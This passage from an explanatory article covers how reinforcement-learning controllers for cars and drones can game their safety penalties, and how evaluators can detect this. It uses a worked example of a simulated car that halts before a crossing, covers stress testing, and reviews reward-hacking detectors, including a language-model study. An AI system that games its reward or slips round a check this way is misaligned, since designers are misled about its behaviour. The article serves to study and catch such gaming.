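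The hardware evidence is narrower. Cao and colleagues tested their blending method on a physical cart-pole, a cart that moves to keep a pole upright, not a vehicle. Krasowski and colleagues found few real-world applications, though they mention a 2023 study by Kochdumper and others that used a physical one-tenth-scale racing car. In the two Crazyflie studies from 2024, drones followed a set path, which leaves a controller little opportunity to game anything.

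### Can designers check the rule itself?

Shields face the same objection as constraints, that they only move the specification problem, here into the shield's own rule. The standard reply is that designers can check a short rule much more thoroughly than a reward. The water-tank game, for example, has 602 states, so a computer can check every move the model allows. A reward's effects are harder to check because they depend on which behavior training produces.

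This reply is convincing about enforcement. An exhaustive check can prove that the vehicle will keep to the rule as long as the model is right, but not that the rule expresses what the designers wanted. A shield for the Tartu cars might enforce "the car's outline never touches a red stop line" and pass every check, but the cars could still drive around the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

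Checking can reveal such a gap if the designers write a second, broader rule. They could use a computer to search for any permitted drive in which a car enters the junction on red. The search would find the route through the oncoming lane, but only if the model lets cars cross into that lane.

Closing the gap can cause other problems. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest "always driving in the correct lane" as one rule for autonomous vehicles. This rule would stop the cars from going round the line, but it would also stop them from passing the vehicles parked along the Tartu roads unless the designers added an exception. Each exception makes the rule longer and harder to check.

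Some rules also permit outcomes that people would call unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues explain that researchers often settle for "legal safety", which doesn't count an unavoidable crash as a violation if another road user caused it. This is a sensible way to make a guarantee possible, but passengers may assume that "provably safe" means something stronger.

Other behaviour is hard to express as a short rule. Sisask and colleagues had no general algorithm for deciding whether a car had yielded, so they couldn't have written a shield for it. The safety check can instead be learned. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned estimate of which actions are safe and a learned fallback for when it finds none. Its controllers train with the same filter they use afterwards, so they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. But designers can't read a learned check as they would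 a short rule, and the reply about exhaustive checking doesn't apply to it in the same way.

The case for a shield is strongest for a geofence, where designers can write the distance they want into the rule and the main uncertainties are wind, braking and measurement error. It is much weaker for city driving, where the rule would have to cover parked vans, ambulances and pedestrians who haven't yet stepped off the kerb.

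## How can an evaluator tell whether a controller is gaming its penalties?

A controller that evades a penalty leaves no violation on record, so a clean safety record can't show whether the controller is gaming its penalties. The evaluator needs a separate measure of what the designers wanted, and must know what score the intended behaviour would have earned. The evaluator can then run further tests to find the cause.

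For example, a hypothetical car drives along a 150-metre street with a pedestrian crossing 100 metres from the start, and each run lasts 40 seconds. The car earns 0.1 points per metre and loses 100 points, at most once per run, if any part of it is on the crossing while a pedestrian is anywhere on the crossing. After training, it stops a metre before the crossing and stays there until the run ends. It might be giving way to someone, it might never have learned to cross, or stopping might score better than crossing.

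### 1. Measure the intent separately

The evaluator starts by describing the intended behaviour without using the penalty's trigger. The invented car, for example, should reach the end of the street without making any pedestrian slow down or step back. For the red lights in Tartu, the evaluator could measure whether a car entered the junction on red by any route. Simulators that reuse the penalty's check for evaluation, such as *TerraZero*, need a separate measure of this kind.

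In 500 runs, the hypothetical car never inconveniences a pedestrian, but it also never reaches the end of the street. It does worse at what its designers intended, which is one of the two conditions for gaming.

### 2. Compare its score with a scripted controller's

Next, the evaluator writes a simple program that drives as the designers intended and scores it with the same written reward. Here, the program stops for anyone on the crossing or about to step onto it, and otherwise drives across. In 8% of runs, someone steps off the far kerb when the car is already on the crossing. That person is a full lane away and doesn't have to slow down, but the car still loses 100 points.

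| Average per run | Scripted car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end of the street | 100% | 0% |
| Points for distance | 15.0 | 9.9 |
| Points lost to the penalty | 8.0 | 0 |
| Return | 7.0 | 9.9 |

The learned car scores higher and behaves worse, so it appears to be gaming the penalty. A tied score would also count as gaming. If the learned car had scored lower, the evaluator should have suspected a learning failure. These figures leave out discounting, but the evaluator should apply the training program's discount factor, because it can change which car scores higher.

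A poor script can make a learning failure look like gaming. Crossing without a penalty earns 5.1 points more than halting, so crossing scores better on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 5.1%. If a more patient script waited until both kerbs were empty and cut the penalty rate to 3%, it would average 12 points, and halting would be a learning failure. The evaluator should therefore try several scripts. If none of them gets the rate below 7%, halting scores better than all of them.

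Large, rare penalties also make the comparison noisy. After 100 runs, the scripted car's average has a standard error of about 2.7 points, almost as large as the 2.9-point gap between the two cars. Reducing the standard error to half the gap takes about 350 runs.

Some intended behaviour, such as yielding at a junction, is too hard to script. A person could instead drive the simulated car, or the evaluator could run recorded human drives through the reward code.

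### 3. Plot the rewards and the distances

A plot of each reward term over a run can show what the controller gains and what it avoids. The invented car's distance points climb to 9.9 and then stay flat for most of the run, while its penalty stays at zero. Plotting the discounted terms also helps, because discounting can shrink a late penalty to almost nothing, as it did for Jumle's landing drone.

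The evaluator should also plot how close the vehicle comes to every boundary in the reward code over many runs. The invented car stops between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the crossing in every run, whereas a car that was giving way would stop there only when a pedestrian was present. A narrow peak like this just outside a boundary suggests that the controller has settled there to avoid the penalty. It isn't proof, because a careful driver also stops just short of a red light.

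### 4. Change the trigger and watch

To test for gaming, an evaluator can either change what a trained controller senses or change the penalty and train a new controller.

The first kind of test identifies what the controller responds to. If the evaluator moves the crossing 20 metres down the street, the invented car halts 20 metres later, and if the evaluator hides the crossing from the car's sensors, the car drives straight over it. The car halts even when the simulation contains no pedestrians, so it isn't giving way. In a longer run, a car that was waiting for a quiet moment would eventually cross, but the invented car stands still for an extra six minutes when the run is extended to 400 seconds. Sisask and colleagues ran this kind of test when they hid the stop lines from their cars.

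A finished controller no longer learns from the reward, so the evaluator has to retrain it after changing the penalty's trigger. Suppose the new trigger counts only pedestrians in the car's own lane. The scripted car now receives the penalty in 1% of runs and averages 14 points, compared with 9.9 for halting. If the retrained car drives across, the old trigger caused the halting. If it still halts, it may have received so many penalties early in training that it stopped trying to cross. Training results vary by chance, so the evaluator should train several cars with each trigger.

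The same experiment would work for other suspected cases. An evaluator could widen the Tartu stop lines to cover the whole road and count how many retrained cars wait for green. The evaluator could also move the camera drone's boundary by 10 metres and check whether the drone's hovering position moves with it.

### 5. Try a second simulator

A second simulator has its own code for detecting violations, so it may record behaviour that the first one misses. CARLA recorded the Tartu cars' use of the oncoming lane in this way, but most of the red-light violations it recorded arose because the two simulators define them differently. An evaluator can separate gaming from differences in definition by applying both simulators' rules to the same recorded drives and examining the cases where the results differ.

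Vehicles can also fail in a second simulator because they handle differently there. Sisask and colleagues' controllers made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. The cars also occasionally hit light poles, which they couldn't sense. The team had left the poles out of the controllers' inputs because CARLA represents each one with a box that extends over the lane.

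Suppose the second simulator counts the last two metres before a crossing as part of the crossing, and so records the invented car as blocking it in every run. The difference in definitions explains that violation, but not the car's failure to reach the end of the street, which happens in both simulators.

### 6. Watch recordings

The last step is to watch a random sample of recordings and sort them by cause. The sample should include runs with no recorded violation, because a loophole that no metric detects will appear only in those runs. Having two people sort the recordings independently shows how much the categories depend on judgement.

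Raw collision counts can mislead unless the evaluator checks what caused each collision. In CARLA, a car driven by Sisask and colleagues' Transformer had 15 collisions with other vehicles. In three of them, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In a fourth, a vehicle drove into oncoming traffic and hit it head-on, and in a fifth, the car was already in a collision when the route began. The controller may have caused only about ten of the 15, or slightly more if it braked without reason before some of the rear-end collisions.

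The recordings could still change the conclusion about the hypothetical car. If they showed a parked van hiding the far kerb, for example, halting might be sensible caution, and the designers would have to reconsider what they wanted. But if the car halts in all 50 recordings with a clear view and an empty road ahead, the evaluator can conclude that it is gaming the penalty because the trigger counts harmless events.

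### What do clean runs prove?

A car can pass all of these checks and still have a fault that appears once in thousands of runs. If violations occur independently with probability p per run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

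| Runs without a violation | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that violations happen in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. If one violation occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator needs about 4,700 runs. Braoui and colleagues' car had no collisions in 25 test runs, but it could still collide in as many as 11% of runs.

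The same rule works for distance. The human drivers in Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison have one collision every 24,800 km, so a car would have to drive about 74,000 km without one to show that it is at least as safe. That takes 86 days of non-stop driving at 36 km/h, so it is much easier to do in a fast simulator than on a road.

The runs have to be independent and resemble the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Repeating one scene 3,000 times with a controller that always reacts the same way adds nothing after the first run. Using the test to choose between controllers also weakens the result. Suppose developers train 20 controllers, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and test each one in 300 runs. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them has no violations. The developers would have to test that controller again in new runs before relying on the bound.

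The bound also covers only the events the evaluator counts. If the invented car completed 3,000 runs without a penalty, that would be good evidence that it rarely triggers the penalty but no evidence that it drives well.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator can search for situations in which the controller fails, which engineers call falsification. This finds rare failures more efficiently than random runs, most of which contain nothing unusual. One version, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to control the vehicle's surroundings. The search program might choose how pedestrians move and how large the sensor errors are. It gains points for causing a failure and loses points for unlikely events, so it looks for the most plausible way to make the vehicle fail.

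In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Random sampling with the same computing time found none at any of the time limits they compared.

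Near-collisions are rare, which helps explain the difference. In one set of almost six million simulated encounters in the paper, a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700. At that rate, an evaluator would have to run about 17,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-collision.

The search can also compare two systems directly. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X led to a near-collision and the older system, TCAS, did not. They searched from 2,700 starting situations, kept the ten best results from each, and found 28 such cases and 39 of the reverse. An evaluator could use this method to look for situations in which a learned car fails and the scripted one doesn't, which would exclude crashes that the script couldn't avoid either.

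A common problem with these searches is that they find unavoidable crashes. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car that approached a crosswalk at 25 mph and ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road. The search found collisions in all three scenarios. In one, the pedestrian kept walking and the car noticed too late, which was a real fault in the car. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. The search counted any collision as a success, so it did not favor those that were the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method also tends to keep finding the same kinds of failure. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of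 failures.

The definition of failure matters even more when the evaluator suspects gaming. A search for cars touching a red line would miss those that drive round it. A search for collisions would find little wrong with the invented car, which rarely hits anyone because it is stationary.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the vehicle is safe. In the 82 encounters where their search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) likewise says that neither stress testing nor estimating failure rates from random runs necessarily covers every possible scenario. A search also doesn't measure how often failures happen, so the evaluator still needs random runs for that.

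### Can software detect gaming automatically?

Automated detectors look for signs of reward hacking in records of training or behaviour. Of the tests considered here, the largest on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks is in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). It used 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Human experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and the detectors labelled the other 13,091 by consensus. Shihab and colleagues calculated accuracy from the expert labels alone, because testing the detectors against their own labels would be circular.

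Experts judged that 78.4% of the episodes the detectors flagged were hacking. The detectors caught 81.7% of all the hacking episodes. The first version of the study attributes these figures to a combination of six detectors. The abstract of the January 2026 revision gives the same figures for the Evaluator Stress Test, which checks whether a score changes when irrelevant features do, so it is unclear which method the figures describe.

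This accuracy may not carry over to vehicles. The study gives no separate results for cars or drones. Its tests held back whole combinations of environment and training algorithm, but a detector could still have learned from the same environment with a different algorithm, which would make the test easier than recognising gaming in an unfamiliar task.

The share of false alarms also depends on how common hacking is. The experts found it in 21.3% of episodes, which implies that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the episodes without hacking. Suppose a car games its penalty in 1% of 10,000 runs and the detectors perform equally well on it. They would catch 82 of the 100 gaming runs and wrongly flag about 600 others, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Someone would still have to watch the roughly 700 flagged recordings, but that would take much less time than watching all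 10,000.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors also need a well-defined true objective. An evaluator who has such an objective can already use it to compare the car with a scripted driver.

Pan and colleagues' detection benchmark, Polynomaly, includes traffic control. Each detector receives a trusted controller, which people have checked and found acceptable, and has to classify others as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. This is close to the comparison with a scripted driver. One of the researchers labeled the controllers by comparing their true rewards, so the results depend partly on that person's judgment of what counts as problematic.

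Newer work on language models suggests that evaluators could get more reliable labels by planting the shortcut themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors on six training runs in which the researchers had added bonuses for biases such as self-praise. The researchers knew the shortcut in each run but hid it from the detectors. It was still sometimes hard to tell when the hacking began, and in one run the estimate ranges from step 301 to step 443. Vehicle researchers could build a similar test by adding a known loophole to a simulator, such as a stop line that covers only one lane, and checking whether a detector flags the cars that drive round it.
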